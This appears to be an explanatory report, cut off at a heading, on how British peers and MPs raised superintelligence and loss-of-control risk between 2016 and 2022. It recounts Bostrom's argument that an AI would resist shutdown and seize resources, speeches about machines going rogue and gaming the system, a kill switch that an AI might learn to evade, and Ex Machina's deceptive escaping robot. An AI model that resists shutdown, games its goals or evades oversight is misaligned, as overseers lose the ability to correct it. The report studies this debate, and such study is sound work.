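# British parliamentarians who raised superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk, 2016–2022

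## What the concern was, and how Parliament records its business

Between 2016 and 2022, a small number of members of the British Parliament spoke or asked questions about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They were concerned that such a system might one day be built and escape human control. The most visible of them was the astronomer Lord Rees. Neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across almost all domains, existed at the time. People in 2016 used narrow AI, software that does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or recognising speech.

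It is hard to judge how marginal the worry was at Westminster, because Parliament leaves several kinds of record that carry different weight. The word "superintelligence" can appear in a speech by one peer, a paragraph that MPs of several parties have agreed, or a reply that a civil servant drafted, and mean something quite different in each.

### The argument as it stood in 2016

No known physical law rules out an arrangement of matter that computes better than a human brain, so there is no reason to think that machines must stop at human level. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could then do the same. The hypothesis that this process would improve machines very fast and take them past human level is called the intelligence explosion. If it is right, people might have little time between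 the first machine of roughly human ability and one far more capable than people.

The best-known explanation of why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same few subgoals: to keep itself running, to keep its goal unchanged, to become more intelligent and to acquire resources. One of the book's examples is a machine whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture then unproved. Although the machine does not aim to harm anyone, it might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not finish the calculation if it stopped running.

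That is the extreme case of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The obvious remedy is what researchers call value alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and actions agree with human interests. Bostrom thought this surprisingly difficult, because most goals have unforeseen and unwelcome consequences when written as code, and people would have to get it right for the first superintelligence. Failure could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and writers in this field call a risk of either an existential risk. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers very large harms short of these.

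Bostrom gave no date for human-level AI, which might arrive within years, later in the century or not for centuries. Sceptics questioned the timing. In a *Guardian* review of the book, Caspar Henderson observed that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that predictions of AI overtaking people had already failed in the 1960s, though Henderson too thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The missing date was awkward for a legislature because a minister could accept every step of the argument and still leave the matter to a later government.

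The idea reached a newspaper audience through The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 article by the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine, was then in cinemas, and the four warned readers against dismissing the subject as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that little serious research was being done outside a few non-profit institutes, among them Bostrom's at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The public warnings and the research centres came from overlapping groups of people,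 so they hardly count as independent signs of alarm.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) called the win a watershed, but also noted that AlphaGo could only play Go, that general AI did not yet exist, and that people still disagreed about whether it ever could. The match was good evidence that narrow AI was improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that general AI was near.

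### Jobs, bias and weapons

Members who talked about the risks of AI often meant risks other than superintelligence or catastrophe. Lost jobs were the most familiar worry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. A machine that can drive could put a driver out of work without having general intelligence.

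Another worry was that software would make biased decisions, or decisions that nobody could explain. The committee's example of bias was a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas because its training images were poorly chosen. The committee was also concerned that a patient might want a reason for a treatment based on an algorithm and be unable to get one. These are faults in systems far below human level, which the people in charge can retrain or withdraw once they notice the problem.

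The debate about autonomous weapons comes closer because it is also about human control, though in a narrower sense. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told the committee that a human should always specify the target against which a weapon uses force, and the government's position was that British weapons would always operate under human control. Campaigners feared that commanders would choose to hand a machine the decision to kill. Loss of control in Bostrom's sense would leave people unable to take that decision back from the machine.

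Hawking and the other three scientists had made much the same distinction in The Independent. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

Following that distinction, this report counts a member, committee or minister as raising the concern if they referred to machines beyond human level or beyond human control. It does not count references to harm from AI in general, however grave the harm. Members count whatever their opinion of the idea, so one who brought up superintelligence to scoff at it is included, and the report should record the scoffing too.

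Some passages are borderline. In 2016 the Commons committee devoted several paragraphs to verification, which means checking that a system works as its makers intended. Most of that is ordinary quality assurance and does not count. But the committee also mentioned a reported project by DeepMind and Oxford academics to build a "kill switch", code that would let human overseers interrupt an AI system without the system learning how to avoid the interruption. This narrowly counts, because the problem arises only with a machine that might learn to evade its overseers. Applying the rule takes more than a keyword search, since a search for "human control" will return debates about drones and miss a member who simply says that the machines might take over.

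### The two Houses

Voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons (MPs) but not the members of the House of Lords (peers). There were nearly 800 peers, according to the Civil Service blog post *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). About 700 were life peers, whom the Queen had appointed for life on the Prime Minister's advice. The others were 26 archbishops and bishops and some 90 hereditary peers. Hereditary peers lost the right to sit on 29 April 2026, according to the House of Lords Library.

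Lord Rees sat as a crossbencher, a member of the Lords who belongs to no political party. Many crossbenchers are appointed mainly for their experience outside the House, according to UK Parliament, and an independent commission recommends non-party candidates to the Prime Minister. Party discipline is also looser in the Lords than in the Commons. The House of Lords' *People and Membership* (2021) explains that members represent no constituency and take up the issues that concern them.

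A scientist in the Lords could therefore return to an unfashionable subject year after year without having to please voters or party managers. That makes the Lords the natural place to look for early concern about superintelligence, but concern there is weak evidence that any party, or much of the public, shared it.

### Debates in the chamber

Hansard is the official report of what members say in the chambers of both Houses and in two side rooms for debate, Westminster Hall for the Commons and Grand Committee for the Lords. It is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. It stopped carrying written answers in October 2014, so a search of Hansard alone will miss every written question from 2016 to 2022. Those are in a separate online database.

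A speech in Hansard is sound evidence of what one member thought worth saying. If several speakers make the same point in one debate, that is somewhat better evidence of wider concern. However, members of the Lords put their own names down to speak, so a debate on AI draws those who already care about AI.

A minister or government whip has to respond to every Lords debate that touches government policy, according to the 2024 edition of the *Guide to Parliamentary Work* from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons. A reply therefore doesn't show that the government was particularly interested, and only its content is informative. The minister also has little time, with 12 minutes at the end of a "question for short debate", which lasts 60 or 90 minutes in all, and about 25 minutes at the end of a debate of more than four hours. A minister who doesn't address one peer's remark about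 superintelligence may have thought it foolish, had no agreed line, or run out of time.

A debate usually doesn't decide anything. Most longer debates in the Lords are held on a neutral motion that the House "takes note" of a subject. Members normally let these motions pass, and doing so doesn't signal a view on the subject.

### Select committees

A select committee is a group of members whom one House appoints to inquire into a subject, take evidence and publish an agreed report. The Commons has one for each government department, with up to 11 members, and some that cut across departments. Lords committees do not shadow departments. Some exist only to investigate a single issue and finish within a year, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*.

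In an inquiry, the committee usually publishes terms of reference, invites written evidence from anyone, questions selected witnesses and then agrees a report. Ministers and others on the government payroll may not sit on these committees. According to *Select committees*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, chairs usually try to get every member to endorse the report because unanimity helps build cross-party support for its conclusions.

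An agreed report is therefore the best evidence of how far a concern had spread beyond its enthusiasts, but it is easy to read too much into one. When a committee quotes a witness on superintelligence, it is recording the witness's view, and members commit themselves only in the conclusions and recommendations. Committees also seek unanimity, so an unusual idea may be cut if one member objects. A report that doesn't mention superintelligence could still come from a committee on which two or three members were worried about it.

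The government then owes the committee a formal written reply, called the government response. It has undertaken to send one within two months where possible, but the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. Ministers are not obliged to act on the committee's recommendations. Because responses deal with recommendations, a concern that a report raises without attaching one can easily go unanswered.

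### Questions to ministers

Members can also put questions to the government, aloud in the chamber or in writing. Under the current edition of the House of Lords' *Statements, questions and motions*, a question in the Lords must relate to something for which the government is responsible, and may not be hypothetical or ask the government for an opinion. These rules matter here because the danger was entirely hypothetical in 2016. A peer could not properly ask whether ministers thought superintelligence would be a disaster, but could ask what assessment they had made of the risk or what research they were funding.

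An oral question in the Lords gets ten minutes in total. The minister's first answer should be no longer than about 75 words. Other members may then ask supplementary questions, which can be more revealing than the answer because they show whether anyone else in the chamber wanted to pursue the point.

A member puts a written question to a department, and the answer is published in writing under a minister's name. Policy officials draft much of the answer, and the Civil Service advises them that it helps to have prepared lines ready. The answer is therefore good evidence of the department's line on that date but poor evidence of what the minister privately believed. In the Lords, the government chooses which department replies, so the choice gives some idea of where officials thought the subject belonged.

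A question is weaker evidence than its answer because members can table so many. MPs may table any number, and in the Parliament of 2019–21 they tabled more than 300 on an average sitting day. A peer may table up to 12 a week. A handful of questions about superintelligence over seven years would therefore show little more than that somebody was persistent.

### All-party groups

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no official powers. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), which applied for most of the period, required each group to have four officers and meet twice a year, with a quorum of five members of either House for formal meetings. Groups had to state on the cover of their reports that neither House had approved them. The commissioner also told groups not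 to present themselves in ways that might lead people to confuse them with select committees.

Charities, think tanks and consultancies often run an APPG's secretariat and research its reports, which is allowed if the group discloses the support. The APPG on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2017, had a secretariat whose initial funders included Deloitte, PwC and BP, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*. In the House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), MPs praised the groups for giving access to people whom the political system might otherwise exclude, but warned that commercial interests could in effect buy influence through them. An APPG meeting on superintelligence shows that somebody from outside gained a hearing from a few members, but the groups' published papers seldom record whether those members were persuaded.

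## Speeches in the two chambers

Martin Rees, who sits as Lord Rees of Ludlow, is a Cambridge cosmologist. He became Astronomer Royal in 1995, joined the Lords as a crossbencher in 2005, and was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

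Rees had great scientific standing and a research centre to draw on, but AI was not his field. When he spoke about it in the Lords, he mostly reported other people's views, both the fears and the doubts.

### April 2016: a debate about jobs

On 13 April 2016, a month after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the Conservative peer Lord Borwick opened a question for short debate on *Technology and people*, a nine-page report by the accountancy firm Deloitte. Deloitte's economists had studied employment in England and Wales since 1871 and concluded that technology had created more jobs than it had destroyed. Farming had shrunk from 6.6% of the workforce to 0.2%, for example, while the number of accountants had grown from about 10,000 to 216,000. The debate was limited to 90 minutes, and most speakers to about six (Hansard 2016). They disagreed mainly about whether the pattern would hold for robots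 and AI.

Most of Rees's speech in *Technology and People* (2016) was also about automation and work. He expected machines to take over routine legal work, medical diagnosis and even surgery, and wanted the money that robots "earned" to pay for more carers and teaching assistants. He looked further ahead only in the last three of the speech's eight paragraphs, which he introduced as an indulgence.

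Rees argued that smartphones would have seemed like magic 20 years earlier, so anyone thinking about the middle of the century should keep an open mind, "or at least ajar", about things that sounded like science fiction. He said some "AI evangelists" expected an intelligence explosion, and suggested that, like a nuclear explosion, it might be harder to control than to create. He then asked whether a machine that developed a mind of its own would stay docile or "go rogue", in which case it could get into the internet and the devices connected to it, and manipulate the outside world.

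The nuclear comparison fairly illustrates that people can know how to start a process without knowing how to contain it, but it isn't evidence that AI will behave this way. Physicists understood chain reactions before they built a bomb, whereas in 2016 nobody had seen a machine design a more intelligent one. The phrase "mind of its own" also differs from Bostrom's argument, in which the machine does damage without rebelling. Rees's version was quicker to explain to a busy House, but also easier to dismiss as science fiction.

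Rees also gave the sceptics' case. Some people in the field already wanted guidelines for responsible innovation, like those in biotechnology. Others thought this premature and did not expect artificial intelligence to be more of a worry than "real stupidity" for several decades. Rees said the two camps disagreed only about timescales, "the rate, not the direction, of travel". This overstated their agreement, because they also disagreed about direction. Almost immediately, he said it was unsettled whether machines would become versatile or remain idiots savants, brilliant at one thing and hopeless at the rest.

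Thirteen members spoke, including the minister. The table applies the counting rule, which requires a reference to machines beyond human level or control.

| Speaker | Closest the speech came to the subject | Counts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lord Borwick (Conservative) | Robot receptionists in a Japanese hotel | No |
| Lord Giddens (Labour) | A digital revolution whose outcome nobody can foresee | No |
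| Lord Fox (Liberal Democrat) | The shortage of engineers | No |
| Lord Rees (crossbencher) | An intelligence explosion and a machine that goes rogue | Yes |
| Lord Patten (Conservative) | Driverless cars and chatbots | No |
| Lord Haskel (Labour) | Machines that replace brain as earlier ones replaced brawn | No |
| Lord Holmes (Conservative) | Being happy without complete control of where technology goes | No |
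| Bishop of Derby | Wondering whether he was an "AI evangelist" | No |
| Baroness Rock (Conservative) | Children who will do jobs that do not yet exist | No |
| Lord Addington (Liberal Democrat) | Dictating letters to a computer, once science fiction | No |
| Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | AI that keeps improving itself, and the film *Ex Machina* | Narrowly |
| Lord Mendelsohn (Labour) | Machines that take over cognitive work | No |
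| Baroness Neville-Rolfe (minister) | Machine learning and the game of Go | No |

That makes two out of 13, one of them doubtful. Holmes used the word "control" twice, but he meant control over how technology develops, and he thought people should relax about not having it. The Bishop of Derby's joke that he might ask Rees for the criteria for being an AI evangelist is the only sign that any other speaker had taken in the last part of Rees's speech. Patten and Haskel cited Rees, but on driverless vehicles. Patten advised ministers to listen carefully to Rees and then "just let it happen".

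Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a hereditary peer who had followed the subject for 35 years, is the doubtful case. At Cambridge he had bet a scientist friend that a machine would pass the Turing test in their lifetimes. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a person exchanging typed messages with it could not reliably tell it from a human. When Fairfax first spoke about the subject in the Lords in the early 1980s, some members derided him as a Luddite. By 2016 he was far gloomier than Borwick, and he thought it extraordinary that Deloitte's report did not mention AI.

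Fairfax, though, was worried about unemployment and social disorder, and he brought up self-improving AI only as a threat to lawyers, accountants and other professionals. After his six minutes had run out, he said that AI itself was "probably a subject for debate in 30 years' time rather than now", but that anyone who wanted a snapshot of the future should watch *Ex Machina*. In that film a humanoid robot deceives the man testing it, turns on its maker and escapes, so the recommendation counts, if only marginally, as raising AI risk. Hansard (2026) records Fairfax opening a debate in January 2026 on superintelligence as humanity's most pressing issue.

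Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a junior minister in the business and culture departments, replied for the government. She said Rees had been right to add machine learning, sensors and driverless cars to the discussion, but she did not mention the intelligence explosion or control. She answered Fairfax by saying that she had trained as a company secretary, an occupation that had halved in size according to Deloitte. She also remarked that if people could see the future clearly, bookmakers would be bankrupt. The rest of her reply covered research funding, apprenticeships, school coding lessons and the labour market.

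There is little evidence that the government heard the warning and disregarded it. The debate was about jobs, the minister had a dozen speeches to answer in a few minutes, and neither Rees nor Fairfax had asked her anything about machines escaping control.

### November 2018: a debate about AI

The Lords next discussed the subject at length on 19 November 2018, in a debate on the report of their own committee on artificial intelligence. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the committee, moved that the House take note of the report, and Hansard (2018) records 22 members speaking over three and a half hours. Six of them mentioned superintelligence. More could be expected to do so than in 2016, since the whole debate was about AI.

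Rees was more guarded this time and did not use the phrases "intelligence explosion" or "go rogue". He spent most of his ten minutes on systems below human level, such as software that helps decide prison sentences for reasons no one can explain, or facial recognition that lets a stranger on a train identify you. He summarised *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report from that February to which colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford had contributed. It warned of cheaper cyberattacks, co-ordinated drone attacks and better-targeted misinformation, all of which involve people misusing AI rather than AI acting against people's wishes.

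Near the end Rees gave a reason to doubt that machines would soon match people. A game-playing program improves by playing millions of games, with an immediate reward for each success. To learn how people behave, Rees argued, a machine would have to observe them in real homes and workplaces, where things happen so slowly by a computer's standards that it would be "sensorily deprived". Perhaps machines would never overcome this barrier, but if they did, the speed of their thoughts and reactions could give them advantages over people.

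Machines can learn more about people from their writing than this argument implied, and later language models got most of their knowledge of human behaviour that way. Rees had come closer to this point in 2016, when he noted that computers learned to translate by reading millions of pages of European Union documents.

Rees then contrasted two expert opinions. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of DeepMind's program that learned Go only by playing against itself, had reached its goal years earlier than its makers expected, and DeepMind's staff had come to expect faster progress. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought that such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees did not choose between these views, but said that, "be that as it may", people needed to be aware of AI's potential. He did not explain in this speech why anyone thought a superintelligent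 machine would be dangerous.

Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, observed that Rees had not said much that day about his work on the prospects for humanity, the subject of a book Rees had published the month before. Brooke had read an outline of that work.

Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour home secretary and defence secretary, gave the best account of how a machine might act in ways its makers did not intend. He said that older machines did specific tasks within limits their designers had set, whereas AI systems were largely opaque and nobody could predict with certainty what they would do in all circumstances. He described specification gaming, in which a machine solves the problem it was given, but by a method people did not intend, much as people find ways to cheat a system. He thought driverless cars might develop bad habits in this way from the goals their makers gave them.

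Reid also spoke of a time "when machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence". He warned that expressing an idea like the public good in a machine's goals would be as important as making the machine intelligent, and far harder. This is the problem of value alignment, though Reid did not use the term. He was closer to Bostrom on this point than Rees was in either speech.

Reid's remedy only partly addressed the problem. He wanted an audit trail, like those in drug manufacturing, linking an AI system's specification, code and testing to named people who would answer for it. He called this "trustable software". He also suggested that an AI system might one day have the legal status of a minor, intelligent but below the age of responsibility. An audit trail would show whom to blame after a machine had done something unintended, and the prospect of blame would presumably make developers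 more careful, but the trail would not let anyone stop a machine that was already doing harm.

The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, took up Reid's description of AI as an alien way of thinking without empathy. He imagined asking such a machine how to fund the National Health Service. It might find that smokers die earlier, that they pay seven times as much in tax as their cancers cost to treat (a Dutch estimate he cited), and that smoking reduces obesity by suppressing the appetite. It would then recommend that more people smoke. Erroll told this as a joke, but his machine, like Bostrom's, does what people asked and ignores everything they forgot to mention.

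Erroll thought that machines were probably already clever enough to start "gaming the system", and that they would do it more as people handed over control to make their lives easier. He was more sceptical of predictions of an AI-driven paradise, which he expected lawyers and safety inspectors to obstruct fairly quickly.

The other three who mentioned machines beyond human level or control were not worried about them. Lord Giddens, a sociologist, had sat on the committee. He admired DeepMind and described at length how its AlphaGo program's defeat of the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in 2017 had set off an "AI fever" in China. But he agreed with the committee that progress in deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, was not progress towards AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He believed there were "good logical reasons why this will never happen", but did not give them. His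 view conflicted with Rees's claim in 2016 that people disagreed only about timescales.

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and another member of the committee, said that when he first engaged with AI, conscious machines, killer robots and AGI had kept him awake at night. He now thought those risks were probably more than a generation away. Once the inquiry was under way, he lost sleep over what AI was already doing to politics, jobs and public trust. He had once pictured AI as the Terminator, but now pictured a supermarket loyalty card, quietly collecting data. Lord Suri, a Conservative, mentioned AI "getting out of control and surpassing its creators" only as the plot of *The Terminator* and the *Avengers* films, which he blamed for the public's mistrust.

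Two other speakers came close but are not counted, because neither described a machine beyond human level or control. Clement-Jones complained of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" in the media and said that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", the entrepreneur who had repeatedly called AI a threat to civilisation. Viscount Hanworth, a Labour peer, called the main hazards of AI "familiar and mundane". He meant officials who lacked the mathematics to question their own statistics, and gave school league tables as an example. A looser reading would include Clement-Jones and bring the total to seven.

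Only Rees, Reid and Erroll took the danger seriously, and none of them had sat on the committee. Giddens and the bishop, who had, were relaxed about it. Perhaps nine months of evidence had reassured them. But Clement-Jones told the House that the committee had thought it important to understand AI "here and now", and nine months of studying the present would naturally have kept members' attention there. The bishop's own account fits either explanation.

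Lord Henley, a junior business minister, organised his reply around four themes from a government-commissioned review of the AI industry: access to data, skills, research, and the take-up of AI. He mentioned Rees once, citing his remark that it would be rash to predict the next 20 years, and concluded that the country should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities". That range could include superintelligence, but he did not mention it. He also warned against bad regulation, recalling that a man with a red flag once had to walk in front of early motor cars. Nobody had asked him about loss of control. Rees's one question to him was whether the earnings of robots could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare, and Henley did not answer it.

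In winding up, Clement-Jones praised members for their expertise in "healthcare, defence, film, industry, financial services and the future". "The future" was a friendly joke about Rees, but it was accurate, because the House treated long-term risk as one member's speciality.

### From 2020 to 2022

Clement-Jones brought AI back to the chamber on 12 February 2020, with a question for short debate on decision-making by algorithm in the public sector. He said an investigation had found that some 140 of 408 councils were using privately developed "risk assessment" software, particularly to decide who could claim benefits (Hansard, 2020). None of the first nine speakers mentioned superintelligence or AGI, but they talked a good deal about control, meaning that an official should be able to explain a computer's decision and overrule it. Lord Browne of Ladyton, another former Labour defence secretary,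 wanted human oversight wherever a machine made a value judgement. Lord Addington wanted to "put the brakes on" recruitment software that might screen out dyslexic applicants.

Lord Giddens came nearest to raising superintelligence. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and called this "a pretty awesome statement". He asked how people could hold systems to account when they could not follow the systems' reasoning, which he considered a much bigger problem than a few biased algorithms. But AlphaGo Zero was narrow AI, and Giddens was talking about systems already in use. Lord Taylor of Warwick, a non-affiliated peer, said that an ai is also a small three-toed sloth, so the House should not be in awe of AI.

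In Hansard's *Algorithms* (2020), Baroness Barran, the culture minister, opens her reply by joking that she and Browne are "outcasts" because they had not served on any of the committees. She was exaggerating, but the same peers did speak repeatedly. Clement-Jones, Holmes, Browne, Lord St John of Bletso and the Bishop of Oxford all spoke in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and all of them except Browne had sat on the AI committee. Counting speeches on AI therefore overestimates the number of peers interested in it.

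A month later, on 13 March 2020, the House debated a bill to create a commissioner for future generations and a joint committee of both Houses on the subject. Lord Bird, the crossbencher who co-founded the *Big Issue* magazine, had introduced it. Rees (2020), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate*, welcomed the bill, arguing that urgent matters preoccupy leaders while some of the most threatening issues are global and long-term. That description fits runaway AI, but it fits climate change and pandemics just as well, so the warning is too general to meet the counting rule.

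Bird tried again with a bill that had its second reading on 25 June 2021. According to Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), it would have given a minister in every department a duty to promote the interests of future generations. Neither bill became law. Either one would have given officials a reason to think about distant dangers, including superintelligence, without first agreeing on when any of them might occur.

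The last of the AI debates, on a short follow-up to the AI committee's report, took place in Grand Committee on 25 May 2022. Hansard (2022) records ten speakers, including the minister. Rees did not take part. Clement-Jones began by mentioning Gato, a DeepMind system announced a couple of weeks earlier that could do 604 tasks. Gato was at least relevant to whether narrow AI might broaden into AGI, but Clement-Jones cited it as a sign of how fast the field was moving, then turned to data trusts, regulation and skills. The only other speaker to mention Gato was Lord McNally, a fellow Liberal Democrat, who joked that doing 604 things simultaneously was a perfect description of Clement-Jones.

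Only Browne mentioned AGI, and only in passing. Most of his roughly 14-minute speech was about autonomous weapons. He said the laws of war were not designed for them, and that "once we make the development from AI to AGI" such systems could develop faster than people could keep up with. He also disliked the government's talk of outpacing its adversaries in technology, because he feared that the humans in such a race would think they had crossed the line "but the machines will carry on". These two sentences are blunter than anything Rees said in 2018, and the word "once" suggests that Browne expected AGI to be developed.

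Browne was hardly independent, however. In the 2018 debate he had declared a consultancy with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and mentioned its new collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he called Rees's brainchild. He had met researchers there the week before. He never said where his interest in AGI came from, but Rees's centre is an obvious possibility.

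The other speakers in 2022 took little interest in such ideas. Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of the security service MI5, complained that the media swung between boosterism and "tales of the apocalypse". Holmes called AI "just the latest tools" in human hands, though very powerful ones. The Bishop of Oxford said that even the best AI came nowhere near the complexity of the human mind. McNally said that AI must not "become our masters", but he was adapting an old line about educating the voters, and meant that Parliament should learn enough to keep technology within the law.

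The share of speakers who raised the subject fell from six in 22 to one in ten, but this is poor evidence that interest had fallen. The debate was short, the report under discussion was mostly about how government organised its AI policy, and the member most likely to raise the subject was absent. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the culture department, said that Browne had spoken "very powerfully" about AI in defence and promised a defence AI strategy that summer. He welcomed the debate's optimism but did not mention AGI.

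### Autonomous weapons

Peers spent much more time on autonomous weapons than on superintelligence. In 2018 Browne spent his entire nine-minute speech on them, and at least six other members, including the minister, raised them. In 2022 five of the ten speakers raised them.

In 2018 Browne complained about delays in international talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Since 2016 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against excessively cruel arms, had been considering whether to regulate such weapons, and they had handed the question to a group of government experts. Nearly every delegate agreed that humans should keep ultimate control, but the group had failed yet again to agree on a definition and had recommended only that it should meet again. Clement-Jones added that the Ministry of Defence distinguished automated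 from autonomous weapons in a way that no other country did. Browne wanted Britain to push for proper negotiations and the Lords to hold its own inquiry. Henley replied that the government continued to engage internationally and that he "would not want to go much further than that".

By 2022 the debate had turned to weapons already in use. Browne cited a United Nations report that an autonomous drone had killed people in Libya in 2020. He also cited the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters. Since 1999 courts had presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Browne said that for machines that kill, the law should presume the opposite or insist on meaningful human control. The Bishop of Oxford wanted a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots of all kinds",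 and Baroness Merron, speaking for Labour, asked whether it could be right to let a machine decide to take a life. Parkinson told them that an updated statement of the government's position was coming.

Peers who worried about weapons had a treaty to negotiate, an odd British definition to attack and, by 2022, reported deaths to cite. They could question the minister responsible, and ministers did answer, though not very fully. Nobody asked the minister about superintelligence in the debates of 2016, 2018 and 2022, which probably explains ministers' silence on the subject at least as well as indifference does.

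Even Rees's research centre came up in the 2018 debate mainly for its expertise on weapons. Browne quoted one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, who was about to attend the treaty talks in Geneva with two colleagues. Browne did not mention the centre's views on superintelligence.

Baroness Grender, a Liberal Democrat who had sat on the AI committee, told the House in 2018 that the committee had made clear throughout its report that it was not about robots, but the *Daily Mail* had still run a headline about killer robots. In a later debate, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Holmes recalled the press fixing on a line about killer robots destroying humanity. Such coverage gave members who wanted ministers to act on skills or data good reason to avoid anything that sounded apocalyptic.

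All of these debates took place in the Lords, so they do not show how often MPs raised superintelligence in the Commons chamber. The nearest thing to evidence is Browne's remark in 2018 that members of both Houses had been "largely silent" on autonomous weapons. In 2022 he was still urging the Commons Defence Committee to look into military AI. If MPs said little about weapons that armed forces were already developing, they probably said less about superintelligence, but that is a guess based on one peer's impression.

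## The Commons science committee's inquiry of 2016

MPs discussed machines escaping human control in 2016, in committee rather than in the chamber. On 24 May, six weeks after Rees spoke to the Lords about an intelligence explosion, the Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first of two hearings on robotics and AI. Its members raised the loss of human control more readily than peers did in any of their debates, but the committee's conclusions included very little of what they heard.

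### Why the committee looked at AI

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into artificial intelligence. It said it did so because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee asked for written evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Submissions about superintelligence had to go under the last heading.

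The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page gives an entirely industrial background. The government had named robotics and autonomous systems one of its "eight great technologies", and in March 2015 it had agreed to set up a leadership council for the field. A year later it had not done so, and the committee spent much of a chapter complaining about the delay.

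The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses, six at each hearing. None of the witnesses was a minister, so nobody had to explain the government's view of superintelligence or say whether it had one. In writing, the business department at first listed experts who were discussing the wider effects of AI but did not include itself. When the committee asked again, the department accepted that the government had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise".

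On 6 June the committee's chair, the Conservative Nicola Blackwood, visited DeepMind with two other members, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman. Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, two of the company's founders, talked to them about AlphaGo, health care, ethics and safety. The committee's note of the visit mentions "safe exploration", which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. It does not mention AGI, although building it was DeepMind's declared aim.

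### Written evidence from Oxford and Cambridge

At least five of the 67 submissions came from the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge or from people and groups working with them. Huw Price, Rees's co-founder at the Cambridge centre, sent one in a personal capacity and said it was co-ordinated with another by Simon Beard, a colleague there.

Price wrote only about the long term in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He described how Irving Good had tried to work out what an ultra-intelligent machine would be worth. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes". But Good warned that the machine might do that much harm instead.

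Price thought the main change since 1965 was in the incentives. Nobody knew how long the path to AGI was, but each step would make money or serve some other purpose, such as security, so developers would keep going by default. He thought AGI might be only decades away. He asked the committee to propose a standing body, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, to monitor the long-term future of AI. He argued that its focus on the long term had to be explicit, or short-term concerns would always push the subject aside.

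The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a joint submission with two allied groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They wanted a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose inquiry into fertility treatment in the early 1980s led to a new law and a regulator. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, said its researchers had asked for a broad and global approach, regulatory bodies in industry and government, and a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries. A committee could recommend all of this without taking a view on superintelligence.

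Anyone could send in evidence, so the centres hardly needed sympathetic local MPs, though they may have had them. Blackwood's constituency included part of Oxford, and Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, had sat on the committee earlier in that Parliament.

### The "Terminator" question

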